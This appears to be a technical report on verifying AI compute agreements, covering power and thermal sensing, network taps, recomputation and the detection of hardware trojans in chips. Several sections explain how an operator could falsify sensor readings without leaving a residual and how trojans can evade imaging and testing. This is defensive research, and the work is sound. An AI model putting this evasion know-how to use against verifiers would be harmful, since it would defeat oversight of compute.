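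A dishonest operator might invent records that pass the test. For example, Baker and colleagues say the operator could splice together pieces of different training runs, or write "training" code that merely copies in a finished model. Requiring random starting values and a random order of training data makes such records harder to fake, but researchers have done few experiments on these defences.

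Recomputation covers only the work that the operator declares. To check that nothing else was running, the verifier needs to compare the power meter's reading with the energy that the declared work should have used, which it learns from recomputation.

### Why a splitter is easier to inspect than a processor

The simplest fibre splitter is two strands of glass fused together. It has no circuitry in which to hide a trojan, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope. They can also choose splitters at random, replace them, and take the originals to a laboratory.

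A modern processor can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. Even scanning every layer may not reveal a trojan, because researchers have made trojans by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. These trojans add no components and are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust to help verify nuclear treaties. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

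Simple devices alone are not enough, because turning the light in a fibre into bits takes a sophisticated processor. Cankaya proposes splitting the signal while it is still light, so that each side can process its own copy with its own electronics. The same idea could work for power. Each side could clamp its own coil, like the one in Kimpson's tests, around the same supply cable and compare readings.

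### Intrusion, secrecy and cost

These instruments need extensive physical security. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and every device they touch. Baker and colleagues, citing nuclear inspections as a precedent, suggest that inspectors could read the instruments on site, accompanied by the owner's staff, and that the owner could take apart a random sample of the instruments to look for hidden functions. States might accept these measures in a treaty on dangerous technology, but they would be a lot to ask of a company that only has to report its training runs.

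The sealed room poses the greatest risk to secrecy because the verifier's computers handle the operator's models and customer data there. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, since the verifier would see that no result came out. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, might eventually replace the room. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough proofs in a day to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of the fleet's inference broke the rules. The proofs do not yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding.

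Cankaya thinks the equipment must cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has shown that a complete system could meet these targets. Baker and colleagues note that the most precise monitoring may need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

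### Which parts exist

| Part | Built or tested | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Standard electricity meters; detection of training in simulated data | Detection of training at a real data centre |
| Current probe on a GPU | Kimpson's tests on one H200 | Probes across a large fleet |
| Network tap | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange | A tap for AI traffic that rival states have both tested |
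| Device that strips hidden messages from traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version with its functions fixed in hardware |
| Recomputation | Exact replay of a small language model | The sealed room with three clusters |

Engineers at Amodo Design are testing whether passive splitters work on the fastest data-centre links. The results will help determine whether taps on internal traffic are affordable. Nobody has assembled the whole system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

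### Sites nobody declared

An operator could pass every check at its declared data centre and train a model at an undeclared site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes finding such sites through their heat and electricity use and through the sales records of chip makers and distributors. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to conceal because it uses about as much power as a small city. A site with the 285 chips from the energy balance would draw only a fifth of a megawatt, too little to stand out.

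Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that inspectors can visit a suspicious site but struggle to find data centres that are underground, underwater or disguised as something else. Baker and colleagues also propose that the verifier track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This is easiest for chips not yet made, because the verifier would have to work out where chips already sold had gone.

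## How small a false reading can be caught, and how many sensors must stay honest

Each instrument, on the chip or outside it, gives the verifier another reading to compare with the rest. The value of the comparison depends on how small a false reading it can expose and how many sensors the operator must falsify to avoid detection. Engineers have studied small false readings mostly on simulated phone processors, where the danger is a trojan that makes the phone overheat or slow down. How many sensors the operator must falsify is a mathematical question that control theorists have largely answered.

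### Learning how heat spreads across a chip

Abdelrehim, Patooghy and colleagues, in *BIC* (2022), proposed a way to find a false temperature sensor among the several on a phone's processor. They call it the blind identification countermeasure. It extends the single thermal resistance used earlier to a table of resistances, R, with a row and a column for each core. Under a steady load,

T = R × P

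where T lists how far each core's temperature is above its surroundings and P lists the power of each core. Each entry in R is the number of degrees by which one watt in one core warms another core, or itself.

An illustrative chip has two cores. Each watt a core uses warms that core by 2 °C and the other by 0.5 °C. If only core 1 runs, at 10 watts, the two cores warm by 20 and 5 °C. If only core 2 runs, at the same power, they warm by 5 and 20 °C. If a trojan makes core 1's sensor read 3 °C too low, that sensor shows rises of 17 and 2 °C in the two cases. Dividing by 10 watts changes its row in the table to 1.7 and 0.2 °C per watt, instead of 2.0 and 0.5. Core 2's row stays the same, which shows that the false sensor is in core 1.

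The countermeasure has four phases, which Elshamy, Elahi and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-BPI*, describe as follows:

1. Before the chip goes into use, engineers measure R with calibrated sensors. The result is the golden reference.
2. While the chip runs, software estimates R again from the current readings and raises an alarm if it differs from the golden version by more than a set tolerance.
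3. The software compares parts of the two tables to find the false sensor.
4. It ignores that sensor and estimates the core's temperature from the remaining data.

The method is "blind" because a phone processor measures only its total power, so the software has to work out each core's share. It searches for two tables of positive numbers, R and P, whose product reproduces the measured temperatures. The search can settle on a wrong answer if it starts from a poor guess.

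Abdelrehim and colleagues reported that the countermeasure detected every false sensor, estimated the missing temperature to within about 0.18 °C and slowed the processor by 0.7 per cent.

### What the tests found

That perfect score did not hold for small errors. Elshamy and colleagues simulated a phone processor with six units and a 15-watt power budget, and falsified one sensor at a time by 1 to 15 °C in either direction. Their version of the countermeasure, which starts its search from clusters of similar temperature readings, estimated each unit's power more accurately than the original, with an average error of 0.71 per cent instead of 5.04.

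| Error added to the sensor | Attacks missed, original | Attacks missed, improved | Failures to find the right sensor, original | Failures to find the right sensor, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 °C | 3.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −2 °C | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 °C | 25.5% | 0% | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| +1 °C | 27.3% | 0% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| +2 °C | 19.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| +3 °C | 8.7% | 0% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
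| +5 °C | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 9.1% |

An operator hiding work would lower the reading, and the improved version identified the false sensor every time a reading was too low by 2 °C or more. However, every simulation included a false sensor, so the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. False alarms can be a serious problem for this kind of method. *MATTER* cites a trojan detector by Guo and colleagues that measures how long a chip takes to reach a steady temperature. It caught 84 to 100 per cent of trojans but had false-alarm rates of 1 to 18 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate would mean 1,000 false alarms each time a verifier checked 100,000 honest GPUs.

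In *iThermTroj*, Elahi, Elshamy and colleagues (2025) then designed an attack to defeat the original countermeasure. Their trojan falsifies only some of a sensor's readings, chosen at random. In simulations, the countermeasure missed up to 52 per cent of these attacks. Small machine-learning classifiers did better, missing about 23 per cent when the trojan altered 80 per cent of the readings, 35 per cent when it altered 60 per cent, and 38 per cent when it altered 40 per cent.

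These averages include errors of a fraction of a degree, which are the hardest to detect. The classifiers caught every error above 1 °C when the trojan altered 80 per cent of the readings, but only those above 2 °C when it altered 40 per cent. The paper's abstract claims complete detection above 0.8 °C, which is stronger than any of these results. The classifiers were also trained on examples of the attack they were meant to detect, so they might be worse at detecting an unfamiliar one.

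Intermittent false temperature readings are less useful for hiding AI training than for damaging a phone. On the 700-watt chip in the earlier example, each degree corresponds to 20 watts, so lowering 40 per cent of the readings by 2 °C would hide an average of 16 watts, or about 2 per cent of the chip's power.

The same is true of attacks that keep the average temperature normal. The trojan in *MATTER* first raises the reported temperature by 0.5 to 1 °C and later lowers it by 1.5 to 2 °C. In one simulated run, a processor at 81.9 °C appeared to be at 79.8 °C, just under its limit of 80 °C, and kept running at 4 gigahertz when it should have slowed to 1 gigahertz. An error of about two degrees had this effect because the chip was near its limit. A rule about total computing has no such threshold for each chip, and readings with the correct average could hide when the work took place but not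 the total energy used. *HeatSense* tested a low-overhead on-chip detector against two such attacks and reached an accuracy of up to 82 per cent, 10 to 15 per cent below the best machine-learning models. All of these detection figures for small and intermittent errors come from simulations.

### False readings that leave no residual

The phone studies assume that most of the sensors are honest. If the operator controls enough of them, no detector based on residuals can help, however sensitive it is. Liu and colleagues proved this for electricity networks, and their proof applies to any set of sensors that follows the same equation:

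z = Hx + e + a

- z is the list of readings that the verifier receives.
- x is the list of true quantities the verifier wants to know, such as the power of each chip.
- H is a table of fixed numbers, taken from the physics, that gives the reading each sensor should produce for any x.
- e is the ordinary error of the sensors.
- a is what the operator adds to each reading.

The verifier looks for the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large. Suppose the operator picks any false change c and sets a = Hc. The readings become H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what honest sensors would have reported if the true quantities had been x + c. The best estimate therefore shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

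(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

where z now stands for the readings before the operator altered them. The residual is the same as it was without the attack, so a stricter alarm threshold would only produce more false alarms.

The blind identification countermeasure has this weakness too. If the operator halves the reported total power and every reported temperature rise, the equation T = R × P still holds with the same R, so the software flags nothing.

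To carry out the attack, the operator has to know H and be able to alter every sensor that the change c would affect, which can be a small share of the total. Liu and colleagues simulated a network with 1,122 meters and found that an attacker who wanted to falsify one chosen quantity usually needed to control only 10 of them. Protection therefore depends on how many sensors would respond to the quantity the operator wants to hide and whether the operator can alter them all, rather than on the total number of sensors.

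### An example with three sensors

Suppose the verifier can measure one chip's power in three ways: from the shunt on the board, the chip's temperature, and the warming of the cooling water. The thermal equations convert the last two into watts, so each sensor gives its own estimate. Suppose also that the chip actually draws 700 watts and, for now, that the honest sensors have no error.

| What the operator falsifies | Shunt | Temperature | Water | What the verifier can conclude |
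|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 W | 700 W | 700 W | The power is 700 W |
| Shunt | 350 W | 700 W | 700 W | If only one sensor can be false, the power is 700 W |
| Shunt and temperature | 350 W | 350 W | 700 W | Something is false, but the majority is wrong |
| All three | 350 W | 350 W | 350 W | Nothing looks wrong |

One honest sensor is enough to reveal that somebody is lying. Two are needed to recover the true power.

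Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved the general rule in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. A verifier can recover the true quantities despite q false sensors if and only if removing any 2q sensors would leave enough to determine those quantities. In the three-sensor example, removing any two leaves one, which is enough to determine the power, so the verifier can correct one false sensor. Correcting two would take at least five sensors.

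The number is 2q rather than q because the verifier doesn't know which sensors are false. Suppose that after removing some set of 2q sensors, the remaining readings would fit a true power draw of either 350 or 700 watts. If q of the removed sensors report 350 watts and the other q report 700, either group could be the false one, and the remaining readings can't settle which. The same thing happens when there are only two power sensors and they disagree.

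At best, a verifier can correct false readings from fewer than half of its sensors, such as one out of three or two out of five. Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all systems reach this limit if the verifier watches the readings for long enough, since a change in one quantity gradually affects the others.

Detecting false readings takes fewer honest sensors than correcting them. A verifier can detect that up to q sensors are false if it could still work out the system's state without any q of them, whereas correction requires that it could do so without any 2q. Detection may be enough for a regulator, which can send an inspector to find out which sensor is wrong.

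To correct the readings, the verifier looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the data. Averaging is a poor substitute because it includes the false readings. If one sensor falsely reads 350 watts and two correctly read 700, the average is 583, which is 117 watts too low. Trying every possible set is impractical for a large network, but a computer can check all 4,096 sets for a dozen sensors almost instantly.

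*Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proved that the limit Fawzi and colleagues found for a fixed set of false sensors also holds when the set changes over time, so the operator gains nothing by switching which sensors it falsifies.

Each quantity the verifier does not know makes the sensors less useful. Suppose a technician replaces the thermal paste and nobody measures the new thermal resistance. The chip's temperature then depends on two unknowns, power and resistance, so the verifier cannot use it to confirm either. That leaves only the shunt and water readings as measures of power, and if they disagree, the verifier cannot tell which is false.

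Ordinary sensor errors also make the result less exact in practice than in the theorem. In the earlier example, the shunt and the water measurement might each be wrong by 35 watts. Two honest sensors could then differ by 70 watts, so the verifier would have to tolerate that gap, and an operator could understate the power by about 10 per cent without exceeding it. Adding sensors of the same quality would narrow the gap only if their errors were unrelated.

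### When several sensors count as one

The theorem concerns the number of false sensors, not the work needed to falsify them. Fawzi and colleagues point out that attacking the link between a sensor and the receiver has the same effect as attacking the sensor. If 12 temperature sensors and a shunt all report through the same firmware, one altered program can falsify all 13, so for the verifier they amount to a single sensor.

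A shared power supply can have a similar effect. An analog-to-digital converter measures a voltage by comparing it with a reference voltage. If several sensors share that reference and somebody raises it by 5 per cent, all of their outputs fall by about 5 per cent. A shared signing key also links sensors, because stealing it compromises them all.

The verifier should therefore sort the sensors into groups that one attack could falsify together, and apply the rule to groups instead of individual sensors. In the three-sensor example, the shunt and temperature readings form one group because they usually pass through the same firmware, and the water measurement forms a second because the verifier takes it with its own instruments. With two groups, the verifier can detect that one is false but cannot use a majority vote to find out which, because the operator can make the two chip readings agree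 and outvote the water measurement. The verifier has to either decide in advance to trust the water measurement or add a third group, such as its own current meter on the supply cable.

Which sensors belong together depends on the attacker. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a server with two of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in several ways. The GPUs' own energy counters reported through NVML, while the server's management controller supplied separate readings for the processors, memory, fans and the server as a whole. The study then calculated what was left over:

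other power = whole server − GPUs − processors − memory

If a GPU understated its power by 350 watts, the leftover figure would rise by 350 watts. A trojan inside the GPU could not prevent this, because it has no access to the management controller's measurement of the whole server. The two measurements are therefore independent if the GPU's designer is the adversary. But the operator has administrative control of both the GPU driver and the management controller, so the measurements are not independent if the operator is the adversary.

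Supply chains can link sensors in the same way. Six power meters from one factory could all contain the same trojan, so a verifier worried about that factory should count them as one sensor. Cankaya's sealed computing room applies this principle by using three clusters from separate supply chains.

Some supercomputers already have a second set of power sensors. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) examined on-chip and off-chip sensors together on AMD's MI250X and MI300 accelerators. The researchers wanted to attribute energy use to specific software, but a verifier could compare the same readings to look for tampering if different parties controlled the two sets of sensors.

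### How accurate GPU power readings are

The smallest falsification the verifier can detect depends partly on whether the power sensor's error is constant. If a sensor always reads 4 per cent low, the verifier can measure that error once and correct for it, but random variation is harder to remove.

Most of the error appears to be constant for any one card. Yang and colleagues, who had physical access to 20 GPUs, arrived at the figure of about 5 per cent by comparing reported power with readings from an external meter. On each card, the relationship between reported and true power was almost perfectly linear, but the slope varied from card to card, which they attribute mainly to small manufacturing differences in the shunt resistors. A verifier could therefore remove most of the error by measuring each GPU's slope once with a trusted meter.

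The remaining variation is small. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) repeated the same training workloads four times on six GPUs, with long gaps between the repeats. The standard deviation of the average power was 1.08 per cent on the A100 and between 0.35 and 1.66 per cent on the other NVIDIA GPUs. If a calibrated sensor on a 700-watt chip had a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 7 watts, a discrepancy of three standard deviations would be 21 watts, compared with 35 watts for an uncalibrated sensor.

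The same study suggests that the declared workload could be another source of redundancy. MFU, or model FLOPs utilisation, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. On the A100, a straight-line formula fitted separately for each number format and batch size (the number of examples processed together) predicted power from MFU with a typical error of 2.1 per cent. A single formula for all formats and batch sizes had an error of 12.5 per cent. These formulas were fitted and tested on the same data, so errors on new data would probably be larger. Because the operator supplies the workload description, the verifier would have to check it by other means before counting it as independent evidence.

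*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* also compared GPU-reported power with external measurements of the whole machine, on an L40 data-centre GPU and an older workstation card. The correlation was nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.99. This doesn't rule out tampering, because R² measures only whether the two readings rise and fall together, and a sensor that always reported half the true power would also score nearly 1. An altered shunt would show up in the slope of the line relating the two readings.

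Rahman and Tajdari did measure the slope, with a smart plug on a workstation. From 13,571 pairs of readings, they found that

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU-reported power + 76 W

A GPU that reported half its true power would have produced a slope of about 2. Power supplies waste some electricity as heat, so an accurate sensor should give a slope slightly above 1, and the slope of 0.97 suggests a modest error in the sensor, the plug or the fit. The gap between wall power and GPU power was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. It rose to 180–230 watts when the main processor was under heavy load, so a verifier with only a wall meter would also need to know what the rest of the machine was doing.

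There is less evidence about the newest data-centre chips. Yang and colleagues tested the timing of the power sensor on ten H100s and a GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a processor. On the H100, the sampling gaps described earlier affect the driver's "instant" power reading, whereas the default reading is an average over one second. A verifier should ask for the average, because bursts of work would be harder to hide from it. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) found that an idle H100's power readings were highly repeatable, with a standard deviation of less than 0.17 watts, though an idle chip is the easiest case.

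For Blackwell, *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) sampled the power of B200 and B300 GPUs through NVML 20 times a second, and *Where Does the Energy Go?* read the cards' energy counters 10 times a second. Both sets of figures include any error in the sensors. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) and *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) give an error of 5 per cent for NVIDIA GPUs, which both take from earlier literature. Yang and colleagues made their comparison before Blackwell went on sale. A verifier should treat 5 per cent as an assumption for Blackwell until someone checks the sensors on a good number of those GPUs against trusted meters.

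### From phone processors to data centres

If a check on data-centre GPUs worked as well as the best phone simulations, it would catch any temperature reading that was 2 °C too low. On the 700-watt example chip, the operator could then hide at most 40 watts. Across 100,000 GPUs, that is 4 megawatts, enough to run about 5,700 more of them.

Results would probably be worse in a data centre. Elshamy and colleagues note that phones typically have passive cooling, so R stays nearly constant once measured. In a data centre, R changes whenever the fans speed up or the coolant flows faster. The blind identification countermeasure also needs a temperature reading from each part of the chip, but NVML gives a single figure for the whole GPU. If a chip maker exposed more sensors, they would probably share firmware, so they would count as one sensor against an operator who controlled it.

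The phone studies also assume a different attacker, one who falsifies only one sensor. An operator who controls the server can falsify every reading on it at once, and Elshamy and colleagues name simultaneous attacks as their method's main limitation. The phone results are therefore most relevant to a supply-chain trojan in one sensor, or to a chip that signs its readings, where the operator would have to tamper with each sensor physically.

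The two theorems carry over more easily because they do not depend on the kind of chip. But they assume that the verifier knows the equations linking the readings, and those equations are only approximate for a real GPU.

An experiment on working accelerators could settle how small a false reading can be detected in practice. Researchers would need perhaps 100 current-generation GPUs in a liquid-cooled data centre, with independent meters on the electric current and the cooling water. They would spend the first weeks calibrating each chip, then run ordinary customer work on the GPUs for three months, through hot days, repairs and changes in coolant flow.

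A separate team would then add false readings to copies of the data, understating power by 1 to 20 per cent. In some cases the team would alter one sensor's readings, and in others it would alter several sensors' readings at once so that they agreed with each other. On a few boards, the team would also solder a resistor across the shunt, to check that real tampering affects the readings in the same way as the simulated tampering. The people running the detector would not know which data were false.

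The main result would be a table of missed false readings and false alarms for each size of falsification, with and without the external instruments. The test runs so long in order to measure how often false alarms occur. A hundred GPUs over 90 days would give 9,000 GPU-days of data. If the detector raised no false alarms in that time, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about one in 3,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs could still produce up to about 33 false alarms a day.

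## Whether a hidden circuit in an AI chip can be found

If a trojan sits in the circuit that measures or signs a chip's readings, the chip can draw 700 watts, report 350, sign the false figure with its genuine key and pass attestation. Protected telemetry is therefore only as trustworthy as the silicon that produces it, and much of the disagreement about where to place trust depends on how well anyone can check that silicon. Petrie and Aarne's proposal needs at least one processor that everybody believes is free of trojans, whereas Monfared and colleagues, like Cankaya, look for ways to avoid trusting the GPU.

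A trojan can enter a chip during design or in the factory, and no single method covers both.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Circuits that a designer or supplier added | Anything the factory added | None |
| Logic tests | Trojans that fire during the test | Rare triggers | None |
| Power and delay comparison | Extra circuitry that is large for the area measured | Small dormant circuits, and trojans that the reference chips share | None, except for the few reference chips |
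| Imaging against the layout | Cells that the factory added or swapped | Trojans already in the layout, and cells that look alike | Electron microscopy destroys it |
| Monitoring in use | Trojans that fire and noticeably change the chip's power | Dormant trojans and small changes | None |

### Reviewing the design and testing the logic

A chip begins as code in a hardware description language. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates, and then into a layout that shows where every transistor and wire goes. Reviewers can read the code or simulate it with unusual inputs. They can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has some property for every possible input. For example, they could try to prove that the number the chip signs always equals the number the sensor sent. Unlike testing, such a proof would rule out even the rarest trigger, but it would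 cover only the property that reviewers thought to state.

*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, reports that these methods scale poorly and generally cannot handle several kinds of attack at once. It found no standard platform for checking the security of AI accelerators. Most research has dealt with GPUs, and newer designs such as Groq's language processors remain largely unexamined.

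Who carries out the review matters too. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out that if the designer or a supplier planted the trojan, the culprit would be the one carrying out formal verification.

Once the chip exists, the manufacturer feeds signals into it and checks the answers. These tests look for defects in the intended circuit, so they have no reason to exercise a circuit that isn't in the plans. Random inputs are little better. If the trigger is one particular value of k bits, the chance that n random tests set it off is roughly

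n ÷ 2ᵏ

as long as n is much smaller than 2ᵏ. At a billion tests a second, a 32-bit trigger would fire after about 4 seconds on average. A 64-bit trigger would take 585 years and a 128-bit one about 10²² years. A verifier who could test 100,000 identical chips in parallel would get through the 64-bit case in about two days, but each extra bit doubles the wait and costs the attacker only a few more gates. A trigger that counts inputs, like the one Ahmed and colleagues built, can escape such tests too.

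### Comparing power and delay with a clean chip

A dormant trojan still consists of transistors, which leak a little current and slow down the wires they connect to. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposed looking for these traces. The tester measures the power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of a few chips from a batch and combines the results into a fingerprint that allows for noise. A laboratory then takes those chips apart to check that they are clean. If they are, their fingerprint becomes the golden reference, and the other chips in the batch only have to match it.

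In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. They warned that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design.

AI chips are now far larger than that. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that advanced chips can hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a GPU die of 800 square millimetres, a realistic size, would have about 80 billion. A trojan with one ten-thousandth as many transistors would have 8 million, more than twice as many as the original Pentium processor of 1993, and an attacker needs far fewer.

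Suppose a dormant trojan has 10,000 transistors, the whole chip leaks 70 watts, and every transistor leaks equally. The trojan's share is

70 W × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000009 W

If leakage varies by 5 per cent between trojan-free chips, the standard deviation is 3.5 watts, about 400,000 times the trojan's share. Measuring the same chip repeatedly doesn't help, because its difference from other chips is permanent. Averaging over many chips reduces the error in principle, but only with the square root of their number, so it would take about 160 billion chips to bring the error down to the trojan's share.

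A trojan is easier to detect if the tester measures a smaller part of the chip. Comparing two regions of the same die cancels much of the manufacturing variation, because both were made together. Timing a single signal path isolates an even smaller part. If a signal takes 500 picoseconds to cross a path and the trojan's connection adds 5, the delay rises by 1 per cent, whereas the same trojan adds about a ten-millionth to the chip's leakage. But 1 per cent is still less than the assumed 5 per cent variation, and the tester has to find inputs that exercise the right path among an enormous number of paths.

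A golden reference also has to be free of trojans. Factories print chips through masks, which work like stencils, so a trojan added to a mask ends up in every chip made with it, including the reference chips. Unless someone opens the reference chips and examines them properly, a perfect match may mean only that all the chips have the same trojan.

### Imaging the chip against its layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative public test of imaging, a blind trial on four chips, each made with a finer manufacturing process than the last. The chips consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation, with filler cells in the gaps.

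The chips were already made, so the team couldn't plant trojans in them. Instead, one group altered the design files. It made ten changes at random places in each chip's files, so that the chip appeared to have four extra logic cells and six replaced ones. To find the differences, the other group ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design files.

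| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) says a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, and that the researchers expected a clean room and better software to improve the results.

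Those results are good for small chips, but the method would be very slow on a GPU. The 28-nanometre images covered just under one square millimetre. At the same rates, an 800-square-millimetre die would take one microscope 3.4 years and produce about 300,000 false alarms. Several microscopes could share the work, but GPUs have much finer features, which need sharper images.

### Cells that look alike

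In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the misses. They looked at the vias, vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples into one clean map of dots, then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions.

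Their method found all the planted changes, including the three that the first team missed, but it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. It also showed that some cells with different functions have identical dots, so better pictures of this kind would not tell them apart. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. Most of these pairs have opposite functions, such as an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

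An attacker who picks such a pair, instead of swapping cells at random as in the 2023 trial, can leave no difference visible under the microscope. Dorschel and colleagues needed only two swaps in the layout of a small 28-nanometre processor to give every program full privileges, though they did not manufacture the chip. Their trojan has no trigger, so someone would notice it as soon as an ordinary program reached protected memory. A trojan that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps.

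Designers can remedy this by avoiding the nine cell types in the five pairs. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. On the 28-nanometre design, leaving out the nine types increased the area by only 0.013 per cent and the power by 0.022 per cent. Designers have to make this change before manufacturing, so it can't help with GPUs already in data centres.

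Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common in newer processes. They base this on four libraries, only one of which stands out, and the finest of the four is well behind the processes now used for GPUs.

Imaging of this kind also misses trojans made by changing only the dopants. Some electron-microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult over a whole die. Optical methods may be an alternative. *LAT-UP* (Parvin, Goli and colleagues, 2023) uses contactless optical probing to look for dopant trojans and trojans that use hidden capacitors. *Trojan awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2023) uses a laser to look for dormant trojans in programmable chips, whose circuits an attacker can change even after delivery.

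### What X-rays can add

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can show every layer without destroying it. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland have come closest to the resolution needed to do this. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) describes how they imaged part of a commercial chip from a 7-nanometre process in three dimensions, resolving details as small as 4 nanometres. They moved the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps and reconstructed its structure by computer from the scattered X-rays.

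*Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, by Fattaruso, describes the imaging of a chip sample at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which Fattaruso reports could in theory fall to one hour. An 800-square-millimetre die contains about 40 million pieces of that size, so imaging them all at an hour each would take more than 4,500 years of beam time.

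A related technique, laminography, does not require cutting out a sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute has used it to image a chip made on a 16-nanometre process, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Aidukas and Phillips (2025) cite the ability to image intact dies as one advantage of X-rays over electron microscopy. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining a suspicious spot than to searching a whole GPU, so an inspector would need another test to decide where to look.

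### Trojans built for AI accelerators

Warnecke and colleagues built a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on a programmable chip. As the accelerator loads a model from memory, the trojan recognises certain parameters by where they come from and substitutes others. The stored model never changes, so checking the file's hash does not reveal the substitution.

A hardware trojan that replaced 30 of a traffic-sign model's parameters made it mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign about 78 per cent of the time when a certain pattern covered a sixteenth of the image. On ordinary images, the model was about 94 per cent accurate, the same as the clean model on the same hardware. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 per cent and did not slow it down.

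That trojan takes up a larger share of its chip than the ones Agrawal and colleagues detected in their simulations, so a power comparison might find it. But the comparison needs a clean accelerator as a reference, and none may exist if the supplier put the trojan in the design. The same circuit would also take up a far smaller share of a full-sized GPU, which would make it harder to find.

Testers can also run the same inputs through the accelerator and through ordinary software, and compare the answers. Warnecke and colleagues say this can reveal that something is wrong, but it requires many comparisons and does not identify the trigger. If the test images never contain the trigger pattern, all the answers will agree. Cankaya's proposed recomputation has an advantage because it repeats a random sample of the operator's real work, which would include some triggered cases if the trojan fired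 often enough.

Scrambling the order in which parameters reach the accelerator would stop this trojan from finding its targets, but would not reveal its presence. That might be enough for a verifier who cares only about correct results. Scrambling would not help against a trojan in the circuits that produce telemetry.

### Watching the voltage while the chip runs

A trojan that passes every inspection must still activate to have any effect, and that activity draws power. Voltage responds to a change in power almost at once, faster than the temperatures that Forte and colleagues tracked. When many transistors switch together, the supply voltage dips and signals travel more slowly. An on-chip voltage sensor measures this by sending a signal down a chain of gates and recording how far it gets in a fixed time. Such sensors can take more than 100 million readings a second, whereas a monitor typically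 reads NVML once a second.

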